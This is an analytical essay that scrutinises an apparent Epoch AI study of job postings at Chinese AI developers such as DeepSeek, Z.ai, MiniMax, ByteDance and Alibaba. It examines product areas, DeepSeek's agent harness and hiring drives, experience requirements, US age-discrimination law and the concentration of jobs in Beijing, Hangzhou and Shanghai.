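The postings provide little support for the American half of Epoch's comparison. In March, go-to-market jobs made up almost the same share of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Denain and Hutcheson found ten openings for government sales at each company. Anthropic may well depend more on business customers than OpenAI does, but these numbers don't show it. Wu and colleagues don't separate business sales from marketing for the American labs, so the Chinese figures can't be compared directly with American ones.

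Z.ai's business was quite different from Anthropic's in 2025. Z.ai earned most of its money by installing models on its customers' own machines, while Anthropic keeps its models' parameters private and sells access to them. The two companies became more alike in 2026, when programmers paying for cloud access became Z.ai's main source of revenue. Anthropic sells a similar service, Claude Code. This kind of business needs few salespeople, so the sales postings that inspired the comparison don't explain the similarity.

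MiniMax has moved in the other direction, with consumer products falling from two-thirds of its revenue to just over a third. Comparing it to OpenAI made some sense when the share was higher, although its companion app and video generator are narrower products than ChatGPT. Moonshot's Kimi chatbot is closer to ChatGPT, but without published financial accounts, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is also the main source of income.

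Z.ai's and MiniMax's revenues are also still a fraction of those at the US labs, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. One popular model can change the main source of revenue for a startup this small within six months, so a comparison based on last year's accounts can be out of date before the next ones appear.

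## What the companies are building

Wu and colleagues claim that startups concentrate on language models while ByteDance and Alibaba pursue a wider range of products. Their main evidence is a table of eight product areas, in which a "yes" means the company had at least one posting in that area.

| Area | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax | Z.ai | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
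| Role-play and companions | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image and video generation | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI for science | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robotics | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wearables and other AI hardware | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cars | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Total** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

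### How narrow the startups are

The totals fit the claim, because no startup covers as many areas as ByteDance or Alibaba. But Z.ai covers only one area fewer than ByteDance and two more than MiniMax, so by this measure it looks more like a platform company than a startup.

The first five areas in the table are software and the last three involve physical products. Z.ai had postings in all five software areas, as did ByteDance and Alibaba, and differs from the platform companies only in wearables and cars. DeepSeek had postings in two of the software areas and Moonshot in three, so both can fairly be described as narrow.

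Larger companies also tend to hire in more areas. Z.ai is much larger than MiniMax and Moonshot. DeepSeek had more than 300 employees by the time it released V4, according to Global Times. A larger company usually advertises more jobs, which fill more cells in the table even if its priorities are the same as a smaller company's.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one in every hundred openings at a company is for robotics. The chance of finding at least one robotics job among 47 openings, the number DeepSeek had, is

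1 − 0.99⁴⁷ ≈ 38%.

With 500 openings, the chance is over 99%. DeepSeek could therefore be as interested in robotics as a company ten times its size and still probably have no robotics postings. The table can't show whether DeepSeek covers few areas because it is focused or because it is small.

### Robots, wearables and cars

Z.ai's two robotics jobs are probably research jobs, because they were in X-Lab, a new unit that explores research ideas such as new model designs.

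Alibaba's car job was in the Qwen team. The person hired would develop the algorithms for an in-car voice assistant and get it working in practice. The assistant is a language-model product, so the job is closer to the startups' work than the word "automotive" suggests.

ByteDance and Alibaba both advertised for people to work on robots and wearable hardware. Alibaba's robotics posting listed a passion for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, as a plus.

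Wu and colleagues attributed the difference between the two groups to their different advantages. Large platform companies have a strong position in the supply chains for physical goods and can afford large, risky research projects. Startups have to narrow their focus and build good software. This is Wu and colleagues' explanation, and none of the postings they describe directly supports it.

The supply-chain argument doesn't fit robotics very well. Graylin and colleagues reported that more than 200 robotics firms exhibited at the Shanghai conference in July, so a company doesn't need Alibaba's resources to get robot parts. Graylin considered China's hardware supply chain a strength of the whole industry and thought the main constraint was software, including training and the programs that control how a robot handles objects. A language-model startup already knows how to train large models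 and could leave the hardware to a robot maker. It also has a good reason not to build robots itself, since exhibitors described fierce competition and expected many firms to fail or merge within one to two years.

Supply chains don't explain Alibaba's car assistant either, because a carmaker builds the car. Alibaba needs a carmaker willing to install Qwen. The supply-chain explanation works best for wearables, which somebody has to design, manufacture and ship.

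The part about big research bets is more convincing. In August 2025 ByteDance opened over 5,000 jobs for new graduates and Alibaba opened 7,000, according to TechNode's *China's tech giants kick off 2026 grad hiring drive early* (2025). The recruits' projects included embodied AI, which controls a robot or another physical body. Ten roboticists would be less than 0.2% of either intake but about 3% of a 300-person company.

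DeepSeek has since provided a partial test. It had no robotics posting in June, but on 1 December Yicai noticed that a research job on DeepSeek's website included embodied AI. Applicants had to understand robot data, model training and robot control, and be able to learn from tests in simulation or on real machines. DeepSeek had become much richer in the meantime, though it had not become a hardware manufacturer. It raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in its latest round, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim to Rival Anthropic* (2026).

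Money may not be the whole reason. Graylin had heard by July that DeepSeek was moving towards multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text, because it considered them necessary for AGI. The December posting described the team's mission as giving the model eyes and a body. DeepSeek might have wanted to work on robotics for some time and waited until it could pay for it. That would still fit Epoch's point about room for research bets.

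### Blanks in the table

MiniMax's blank entry for coding is misleading, because the company was already selling coding subscriptions months before the snapshot. The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also listed MiniMax among the Chinese labs that were creating agents before DeepSeek had released one.

The table is blank for MiniMax in coding, one of the areas that mattered most to its growth. The company may already have had enough coding specialists, or it may have advertised for general model engineers in postings that didn't mention coding. Treating the table as a list of products would miss a large part of the business.

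DeepSeek's blank entry for image and video generation is more accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that DeepSeek does no work on images, because the table labels this area "multimodal". Its recent models can answer questions about a picture, but they can't produce one.

In April 2026, two months before the snapshot, DeepSeek's multimodal team published a technical report on a model that reasons about images. The model marks points and boxes on the image as it reasons, for example around each object it is counting, to keep track of which one it is referring to. cnyes' *DeepSeek新模型技術曝光！用「視覺原語」思考 效能超越GPT-5、Claude* reported that the model was built on V4-Flash and had 284 billion parameters.

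On 21 August DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4-Flash that accepts images. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek视觉理解模型性能逼近Opus 4.8* reported that the model came close to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on tests of agents that must use images. QbitAI's *1分钱9张图！DeepSeek视觉模型连夜实测* (2026) tried the model on the night of its release and confirmed that it could not generate images. By October, DeepSeek was reporting gains on visual tests for its main V4.1-Flash model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. None of the eight areas covers this work, although it was well under way in June.

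DeepSeek had already released an image generator, Janus-Pro, in January 2025. It could create images from descriptions and analyse existing images, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. DeepSeek claimed that Janus-Pro beat OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in rankings of image generators. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and its developers listed low image resolution among its limitations.

The accompanying paper, which Willison quotes, says training took about 14 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips across 32 machines. A project of that size needs few people, so DeepSeek could take it up again without advertising jobs. The blank still fairly describes DeepSeek's priorities in 2026, when its new visual models were for understanding images.

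Some of the filled cells are easy to confirm. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 31 July MiniMax released H3, which generates up to 15 seconds of video with sound, and ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.5. Neither release was a surprise. MiniMax already sold the video generator Hailuo.

### DeepSeek's agent harness

Wu and colleagues illustrate the startups' focus on language models with a DeepSeek posting for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer". An agent harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. DeepSeek sums this up as "Model + Harness = Agent". A model on its own only produces text. The harness gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a file editor. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input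 and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is finished.

DeepSeek showed interest in agents well before the snapshot. In March it advertised 17 jobs, including an infrastructure engineer for agents and an expert in evaluating their data, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026). The harness team began hiring in May. According to Yicai, senior DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli wrote on social media that the aim was to match Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

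By the time of the snapshot, the team was looking for researchers, engineers and product managers. Its head, Cui Tianyi, wrote that it was badly short of people and that he was interviewing every day, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN.

DeepSeek released the first version of DeepSeek Harness, a developer preview with source code, on 13 August, 51 days after the snapshot. According to DeepSeek, every capability is a plugin, including the model, the tools, the storage and the user interface, so developers can replace any of them without changing the main code. The software also logs all the model's input, so developers can trace how an agent made a mistake and restart it from an earlier point. A minimal mode gives the model only a command line and a file editor, which makes it easier to compare models.

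DeepSeek's Harness became broader than the company's recruiting had suggested. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) compared it to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, rather than Claude Code. A desktop version followed on 29 September, and DeepSeek now promotes the software for documents, spreadsheets and slides as well as programming.

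On 31 October the harness team released a prototype called "Super-agent", which follows developers' group chats and suggests fixes for coding problems before anyone asks. By 4 November DeepSeek was reporting 1.54 million daily users, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*.

DeepSeek's harness is probably the best example in the analysis of a posting that revealed a coming product. Outsiders seem to have learned about it through DeepSeek's recruiting, whereas OpenAI's March postings mostly added details to projects that were already public. But much of the useful information came from Chen and Cui's social media posts, which a researcher who collected only the careers page would have missed.

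The table doesn't show how important each project was, so DeepSeek's one mark for coding and one for role-play and companions look equally important. It's unclear what the second mark refers to, but it may be a job managing data for "emotional intelligence", which Yicai found among DeepSeek's openings two days after the snapshot. That job could be for a companion product or for making the chatbot more pleasant to talk to.

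### DeepSeek's hiring after the snapshot

On 25 June, the day after Epoch published, DeepSeek announced that it was trying to "at least double the size of every department". *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reports that the company listed 33 positions in seven categories. They included engineers for pre-training data and computing clusters, and managers for specialised data in medicine, law and foreign languages other than English. Yicai counted eight positions in software development and algorithms, some of them in the harness team. DeepSeek was also hiring for its data centres and its personnel and administration departments.

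DeepSeek began a second hiring drive on 7 September. It wanted about 150 engineers, a demand that Cui called unprecedented, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek拟招聘150名工程师 加强AI智能体基建*. *DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗* (Mengchen, 2026) put the company's total staff at 300 to 500, so this drive alone would increase it by 30% to 50%.

DeepSeek advertised all 150 openings under two job titles. Server-side engineers would work in six fields, including the platform DeepSeek's researchers use, parts of the agent framework, and online services for tens of millions of daily users. "Agent elastic computing" engineers would work on either the platform or the underlying systems. In a count like Epoch's, these openings would have appeared as two to eight postings, depending on whether DeepSeek listed each field separately.

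Counts of DeepSeek's openings from 2026 vary for this reason and because they come from different places.

| Date | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Openings that Bloomberg reported | 17 |
| Around 23 June | Jobs on the recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin | 121 |
| 23 June | Postings on DeepSeek's careers site | 47 |
| 25 June | Positions in DeepSeek's announcement | 33 |
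| 7 September | People DeepSeek wanted to hire | about 150 |

Comparing the 47 postings on 23 June with the 33 positions two days later would suggest that DeepSeek was cutting back, just as it announced plans to double in size. UDN reported 121 jobs on BOSS Zhipin, which may include duplicates, such as one job listed in both Beijing and Hangzhou, and may also include jobs missing from the careers site. If jobs were missing, Epoch's sample for DeepSeek was incomplete even on the day it was collected.

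Epoch was also unlucky with the date, because a snapshot taken a week later would have included the announcement and shown that DeepSeek was about to expand in every area. Wu and colleagues could not have known this. The snapshot gave a poor indication of how much work DeepSeek would take on, but their main conclusion, that the company was building agents on top of its language models, turned out to be right.

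### A drive without research posts

None of the 150 openings in September was for AI research. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that this marked a shift in the industry's competition from training models to building systems. But much of the engineering work in the postings was meant to support training.

The "elastic computing" jobs were for DSec, DeepSeek's platform for running agents. To learn to act as an agent, a model has to attempt a great many tasks, and each attempt needs a safe, separate computing environment. DSec records each attempt, and DeepSeek can use the record to train or test the model. UDN's *Agent基建新戰場 DeepSeek招150人加碼工程化* reports that one posting told applicants their work would directly determine the diversity and efficiency of agent training.

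DeepSeek was also still looking for researchers. The Beijing News reported that the June drive had a category for deep-learning researchers and a "frontier researcher" role on subjects such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training. The embodied-AI job in December was a research post too. The September drive filled one particular gap, and anyone who looked only that week would have overestimated the shift towards engineering.

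DeepSeek was still expanding rapidly in late October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). In November it advertised jobs working on two new kinds of agent, one for office work and one that operates a computer the way a person does. The recruits would find the agents' weaknesses, design tests and build better training data, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 招聘新岗位，加码 AI 智能体开发*.

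DeepSeek was also looking for chip designers, a field that Epoch's table doesn't cover. If Epoch had repeated its analysis at the beginning of December, the table would have listed at least one more area for DeepSeek, robotics, but would still have grouped the company's largest new projects in a single row.

### Safety research

The table has no category for safety research (work to make AI systems behave as intended and to find dangerous abilities before release). Wu and colleagues don't mention whether any of the 1,604 postings were for such work, so their analysis provides no evidence about whether the companies were hiring for it.

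The reports of DeepSeek's hiring mention cybersecurity jobs but no safety research. The November openings called for skills in exploiting software vulnerabilities, auditing code, tracing attacks and finding flaws automatically, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek扩大AI代理团队招聘 加速布局自动化办公*. The Strategist interpreted DeepSeek's summer listings as a sign that it planned an agent with cybersecurity skills, so some of the security work may be for a product.

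None of the seven categories in DeepSeek's June hiring drive was for safety research. The research positions could still have included a safety job, or existing researchers could do some of this work. Safety jobs are harder to count because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A search for it would find jobs protecting the company's servers as well as jobs studying whether a model might deceive its users.

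Evidence about the other five companies is less direct. After talking to people at the July conference, Graylin reported that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, rarely as a research priority, and that they paid little attention to the risk of losing control of advanced AI. The government's rules mostly concern the content that models produce, so if he is right, many of the people who do safety work at these companies probably work in compliance or content review, and a search for "safety researcher" would miss them.

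Paul Triolo saw more safety work outside the companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institution that trains its own models, runs an AI safety programme that includes interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Research groups in Beijing study catastrophic risks and the risks of autonomous agents. Epoch's sample did not include their job postings.

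## How experience and location compare with American labs

The six Chinese companies ask for much less work experience than the American labs do. Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind asked for at least 5.5 years on average in their technical postings, compared with 1.6 at the Chinese companies. When they counted only postings that gave a figure, the American average stayed at 5.5 but the Chinese one rose to 3.4. The gap is therefore 3.9 years if postings without a figure are included and 2.1 years if they are left out.

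### Postings that give no figure

Two notes in the analysis conflict on how to count postings that don't state an experience requirement. According to one, they all count as asking for zero years. According to the other, which describes the chart, only campus postings count as zero, and the average leaves out the rest. For example, if ByteDance advertised for a senior engineer without giving a number of years, the posting would lower the Chinese average under the first rule but have no effect under the second.

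The two Chinese averages show roughly how many zeros there were. A zero adds a posting but no years, so if Wu and colleagues pooled all the Chinese postings, the share that gave a figure was

1.6 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 47%,

and about 53% were zeros. This calculation doesn't work if they averaged each company's postings first and then averaged the six results, because DeepSeek's few postings would then count as much as ByteDance's.

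Campus postings made up nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles. If these are the same technical jobs as in the chart, the two rules give very different sets of postings.

| Chinese technical postings | If every posting without a figure counts as zero | If only campus postings count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Give a figure | 47% | 18% |
| Campus recruitment | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 33% (counted as zero) | 62% (left out) |

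Campus postings must make up 53% of the postings averaged in the last column, so that average covers only about 38% of the total.

Wu and colleagues probably used the second rule. Under the first, the American average would have fallen too, unless fewer than 2% of American postings omitted the number of years. The chart's sample of 1,258 postings also looks too small for the first rule, which would have included every technical posting at all ten companies. The Chinese companies alone had 1,604 openings of all kinds, and OpenAI had about 700 in March, based on Denain and Hutcheson's figure of 21 chip roles, or 3% of the total.

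If so, the average of 1.6 mainly reflects how many campus postings were open on 23 June, which depends on the season. *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Baidu opened its recruitment of 2027 graduates on 9 July and that ByteDance and Alibaba followed in early August, so the snapshot came before the main season started. With twice as many campus postings and no other changes, the Chinese average would have dropped from 1.6 years to about 1.0, while the average of 3.4 would have stayed the same.

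Chinese companies ask for less experience than American labs, by about two years among postings that state a figure. The larger claim, that American labs ask for more than three times as much, depends on the campus postings. Even the two-year gap may be based on fewer than a fifth of the Chinese technical postings, and employers may be more likely to state a figure for senior jobs.

Experience ranges also complicate the comparison, because Epoch AI used only the lower end. According to Global Times, DeepSeek's 150 engineering openings in September were for senior engineers with two to ten years of experience. A posting with that range would count as two years, below the Chinese average of 3.4, even though DeepSeek would accept someone with ten.

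The comparison also mixes different kinds of technical work. OpenAI was hiring chip designers in March, and Anthropic wanted a mechanical engineer to direct outside firms designing data-centre cooling, a job a new graduate could hardly do. If the American labs had more openings of this kind, their average experience requirement would be higher even if they asked for as much experience as ByteDance for the same job. Comparing only inference engineers, for example, would be a better test, but Wu and colleagues don't break down the figures by type of job.

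### Why the Chinese companies ask for less

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the Chinese government, which presses universities to rely mainly on campus recruitment to help graduates find jobs. The Ministry of Education runs recurring campaigns, partly to give every graduate looking for work at least five job listings.

These campaigns help explain why so many Chinese companies have a separate channel for graduates, and therefore why Epoch AI found so many postings it could count as requiring zero years of experience. They don't explain as well why a company would want to hire graduates, since the government is urging universities to find jobs for them, and a company can meet a target for listings without hiring anyone. Nearly 30% of the 6,352 companies that the recruitment platform 51job surveyed were recruiting AI staff on campus, according to Global Times' *AI talent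 demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan*. Many of the other 70% may not need AI staff, but the figure suggests that companies can choose whether to recruit on campus.

High pay is better evidence that AI companies want these graduates for their own reasons, because a company that only wanted to please the ministry would not offer it. Max Xiao, who runs a Chinese recruitment firm for AI companies, said on a podcast translated in Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For* that some new PhDs from the top universities get offers worth 3 million yuan (about $445,000) a year, a figure that usually includes shares and bonuses as well as cash. He said most people in the field earn 300,000 to 500,000 yuan in cash.

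Xiao's example also shows that "zero years" can be misleading, since a new PhD may have spent five years training neural networks and still count as having no work experience. Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) reports, in an AI-generated summary, that Moonshot takes very few graduates and requires top academic results. According to the same summary, even six months at DeepSeek can considerably raise a person's market value. Graduates therefore have good reason to compete for these jobs, and the companies can be selective without asking for experience.

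DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company "hires on ability, not experience", which Wu and colleagues cite as a sign that founders have embraced campus recruitment. But DeepSeek required at least two years of experience for all its September openings. Liang may have been thinking mainly of researchers, and the September drive was only for engineers. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that DeepSeek was turning from a small research organisation into a large service provider and was filling gaps in engineering and operations. A company can train a clever graduate to do research over several years, but if its systems are growing now, it needs people who have already run large ones.

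If that is the reason, part of the gap with America could close as the Chinese startups grow. It would not close entirely, because ByteDance and Alibaba have run huge online services for years and still recruit heavily on campus. ByteDance's Top Seed programme targets current students and recent graduates. This is evidence of a preference, but Wu and colleagues don't give the number of places, so its effect on the average is unclear. ByteDance's internships are better evidence of scale. In March it announced plans for more than 7,000 interns, over 60% in research and development, according to ECNS's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026). These interns work across ByteDance, so only some will join Seed.

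A shortage of experienced people may also have kept requirements low. Employers tend to ask for more when applicants are plentiful, as they did in the Great Recession, so they should ask for less when applicants are scarce. ECNS reported figures from the professional network Maimai showing one qualified candidate for every seven vacancies in high-performance computing at the end of February. Xiao made a similar point about people who have trained large models, whose number can't be increased quickly. He added that employers used to look at years in a role but now care more about judgement and taste. However, the American labs are dealing with the same new technology and still ask for more experience.

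AI employers across China generally require more experience than the six companies do. A 51job report from July found that 60% of AI postings were for people with five to ten years of experience in a particular industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Artificial Intelligence Job Boom with Rising Salaries and Strict Experience Requirements* (2026). These postings came from 22 sectors, and a hospital or car factory that wants to use AI may well need someone who knows medicine or manufacturing. If the figure is right, low experience requirements are typical of leading model developers, and perhaps of large technology firms, but not of Chinese employers in general. A nationwide explanation, such as the ministry's campaigns, can't account for that difference.

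By contrast, most AI-related positions in the 2021 postings that Gehlhaus and colleagues studied were junior. Nearly all of those postings also came from 51job, so the choice of job board doesn't explain the difference. The 2021 study's very broad definition of an AI job might explain it. Employers may also have become more demanding over five years, but comparing two studies that define AI jobs differently can't show that.

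Age could also matter, since Chinese technology firms have a reputation for preferring workers under about 35. The averages in Epoch AI's chart are poor evidence of this because they use the lower end of each experience range, and a minimum of zero years doesn't exclude a 45-year-old. A preference for younger workers would appear in maximum requirements, which Epoch AI discarded, or in campus postings, which are open only to students and recent graduates. DeepSeek's upper limit of ten years would exclude most people over 35 if the company enforced it, but it may only have described how senior the jobs were.

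### Age discrimination law in the United States

Wu and colleagues suggest that this approach to hiring "might actually violate the law in the US". The warning is fair for advertisements for jobs reserved for recent graduates, but not for those that only ask for little experience.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over. The EEOC's rules, *Age Discrimination in Employment Act* (2014), state that job advertisements with terms such as "college student" or "recent college graduate" violate the Act unless an exception applies. The US Department of Labor gives "recent college graduates" as an example of a forbidden phrase in its guidance on hiring by federal agencies. The main exception is for jobs in which age is a genuine occupational requirement, and writing software is unlikely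 to be one of them. If ByteDance advertised Top Seed in California in the terms Wu and colleagues describe, it would probably break this rule.

A posting that asks for no experience is different, because a 50-year-old can apply too. The Act also allows employers to ask for many years of experience, since it doesn't protect younger applicants from a preference for older ones. It is harder to say whether an employer can set a maximum number of years.

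In 2014 the medical technology company CareFusion advertised for a lawyer with three to seven years of experience and "no more than 7 years". Dale Kleber, who was 58 and had more experience than that, applied, but CareFusion hired a 29-year-old. Kleber sued for disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of their age, and for disparate impact, which means using a rule that harms older people more than younger ones, whatever the employer intended. He later dropped the disparate treatment claim so that he could appeal on disparate impact.

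In *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp* (2019), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against him by eight votes to four. The majority held that outside applicants can't sue for disparate impact under the Act, because its section on disparate impact protects a person's "status as an employee", which an applicant doesn't have yet. The judges also compared the Act with Title VII, the law against discrimination by race and sex. In 1972 Congress added "applicants for employment" to the matching section of Title VII, but it never did so for age. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, had read the section the same way in 2016.

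Gray (2019), in *Seventh Circuit Rules Age Bias Protections Don't Extend to Prospective Employees*, told employers that the *Kleber* decision let them seek recent graduates or people with limited experience without risking certain claims. But all the parties in *Kleber* agreed that applicants could still sue for disparate treatment, and openly advertising for recent graduates is useful evidence of intent.

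Neither court's rulings bind judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco took the opposite view, ruling that job applicants could bring disparate-impact claims under the Act against Workday, whose software screens applications, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the Act covers applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit could still disagree with her later.

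Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin also allowed claims under California employment law because Workday allegedly designed and ran its screening tools in the state, even though some of the applicants lived elsewhere. An AI lab that screens applicants from San Francisco could therefore face similar claims from people across the country.

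A case against the defence company RTX, formerly Raytheon, is closer to the Chinese campus postings. The plaintiffs object to advertisements that asked for recent graduates or, according to CBS News, for applicants with less than 24 months of relevant experience. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Outten & Golden say in *Goldstein v. RTX Corp* that the EEOC found in 2021 that RTX's postings violated the Act. Bloomberg Law's *RTX Suit Over Job Ads Targeting Recent Grads Gets Class Status* (2025) reported that a federal court in Delaware conditionally allowed the case to proceed as a collective action in December 2025. The court has not decided whether RTX broke the law. The ruling in *Kleber* would not end the case, because the plaintiffs are suing over disparate treatment and the advertisements themselves.

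Campus recruitment without such wording is less clearly illegal. *Could College Recruitment Programs Be Considered Unlawful?* (Maurer, 2017) describes a lawsuit against the accounting firm PwC that tested whether an employer could be liable for recruiting so heavily at universities that older applicants lost out. This is close to a claim of disparate impact, on which the courts disagree. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs, like those suing Workday, can still use it.

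American technology companies have advertised for new graduates despite the law. When Fortune (2014) asked Yahoo and other companies about their "new grad" postings, most of them, including Yahoo, removed the postings, but many companies it hadn't contacted continued to post similar ones. The law has probably reduced the use of such wording more than the hiring of new graduates.

This could affect Epoch's comparison in a way Wu and colleagues don't mention. Suppose ByteDance and OpenAI each want to hire a graduate. ByteDance labels the job as campus recruitment, and Epoch AI counts it as zero years. OpenAI follows its lawyers' advice to avoid age-related wording and doesn't mention years of experience. Under the rule Epoch AI probably used, OpenAI's posting drops out of the average. American law would then make the measured gap larger than the real one, even if both companies hired the same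 people. Nobody can tell from the published averages how often this happens.

### Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai

Wu and colleagues found that 93% of the Chinese companies' postings with a stated location named Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, including 63% that named Beijing.

These percentages count a posting in full for every city it lists, but the map in the analysis divides it equally among the cities. If a company's only posting is for a job in either Beijing or Shenzhen, Beijing's share is 100%, and so is the share of postings that name at least one of the three hubs. The map adds half a job to each city, so only 50% is in a hub. Beijing's share of the map therefore can't exceed 63%, and it is lower if any of the Beijing postings also list another city. The remaining 37% is not the share of postings that list other cities, because many of the Beijing postings may also list Hangzhou or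 Shanghai.

At most 112 jobs, or 7% of the postings, named none of the three hubs. These must include DeepSeek's data-centre job in Inner Mongolia and any of MiniMax's foreign jobs, including the 16 in San Francisco, that didn't also list a Chinese hub, which leaves very few for the rest of China.

Epoch AI's choice of companies explains much of this pattern. The three hubs are the six companies' home cities. ByteDance, for example, is based in Beijing and Alibaba in Hangzhou. Shenzhen would almost certainly have been a fourth hub if Epoch AI had included Tencent and Huawei, which are both based there. The companies also hire outside their home cities. DeepSeek's June hiring drive had openings in Beijing as well as in Hangzhou, its home city, according to Global Times.

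China's AI jobs as a whole are much more spread out than those in Epoch's sample. *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023), a follow-up to the study of 2021 job boards, covered 58,229 technical postings that mentioned an AI keyword. The jobs were in 248 cities, with 71% in the top ten. Shanghai had the most, followed by Shenzhen and then Beijing, which had 4,527 postings, or about 8%, compared with 63% in Epoch's sample. Suzhou, a city near Shanghai that Wu and colleagues don't mention, came sixth with 6.5%, and about half of its AI postings mentioned robotics.

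| Region | Share of AI postings in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Yangtze River Delta (including Shanghai, Hangzhou and Suzhou) | 41% |
| Pearl River Delta (including Shenzhen) | 29% |
| Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei | 9% |

The two southern regions together had 70% of the postings. They still had nearly 70% in 51job's July 2026 report, according to ChinaTechNews, so the pattern has probably changed little. Both figures rely mainly on the same job board, and employers in Beijing may prefer other boards, but only an enormous bias could turn 63% into 8%. The difference more likely arises because Beijing has many of the companies that build leading language models, while companies that use AI in factories, robots and other products are mostly further south.

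### Subsidies and universities

Wu and colleagues suggest that China may have several hubs because provinces compete by subsidising local companies, hoping to produce their own champions, and because strong universities in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang (the province around Hangzhou) supply talent nearby.

Local governments compete for AI companies and skilled workers. After China published its national AI plan in 2017, many wrote their own plans with incentives for both, according to Peterson and colleagues. Graylin and colleagues report that in 2026 local governments were offering AI firms office space, faster logistics, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders. Firms often described that access as the most valuable part. Regional leaders have a strong motive to help because their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability.

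Subsidies explain the number of hubs better than their location. Nearly every province wants AI companies, so competition between provinces alone should spread the companies widely, yet the leading developers are in three rich cities. Graylin and colleagues also write that local governments increasingly ask for shares in startups, which companies with foreign ambitions often resist because state ownership can hurt them abroad. A company with plenty of private investors has less reason to move for a free office.

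The evidence for universities is mixed. The link is direct for Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua in Beijing. Xiao said the best-paid PhDs come from Tsinghua and Peking University in Beijing, and from Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong in Shanghai. None of the four is in Hangzhou, although Zhejiang University is.

Peterson and colleagues compared each province's undergraduate AI programmes with its AI job postings and found that the number of universities teaching AI is a poor guide to where the jobs are.

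| Province or municipality | AI degree programmes | AI postings in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 33 | 1,048 |
| Jiangsu | 32 | 8,519 |
| Beijing | 30 | 4,527 |
| Henan | 24 | 392 |

Shandong had the most programmes in China but an eighth as many postings as Jiangsu. Its graduates may leave to find work. In a government survey that Peterson and colleagues cite, 78% of AI professionals intended to work in one of the three main regions. If graduates are willing to move, a company doesn't have to be near their university, and good jobs may attract talent to a city as much as the reverse. The quality of a few universities could still matter more than the number of programmes, especially for companies that hire as selectively as Moonshot.

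Universities also don't explain the difference between the two countries. America has excellent computer science departments far from San Francisco, but its leading AI labs are less spread out than China's. Individual companies' histories may matter just as much. Alibaba made Hangzhou a technology centre long before anyone trained a large language model there, and with only six companies in the sample, one founder's choice of home city is enough to create a hub.

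### The figure for San Francisco

According to Wu and colleagues, about 85% of job postings at the leading American labs are "based in San Francisco alone". Beijing's 63% is a better comparison than the Chinese figure of 93%, which covers three cities.

The 85% is hard to reconcile with Epoch's own study from three months earlier. In March, go-to-market jobs were 31% of Anthropic's openings, and Denain and Hutcheson found that 52% of its sales roles were in the US. The other 48% were abroad, which means that foreign sales jobs made up

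31% × 48% ≈ 15%

of all Anthropic's openings. San Francisco could have reached 85% only if it had every other job at the company, including all the American sales jobs. The same calculation for OpenAI (28% × 45%) gives about 13%, so its maximum was 87%. OpenAI also had two hardware and operations jobs in Singapore.

The other two labs make the figure even less likely. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and xAI was advertising government sales jobs in London and Dubai. A change in hiring between March and June could explain the figure only if the labs had stopped most of their foreign recruitment.

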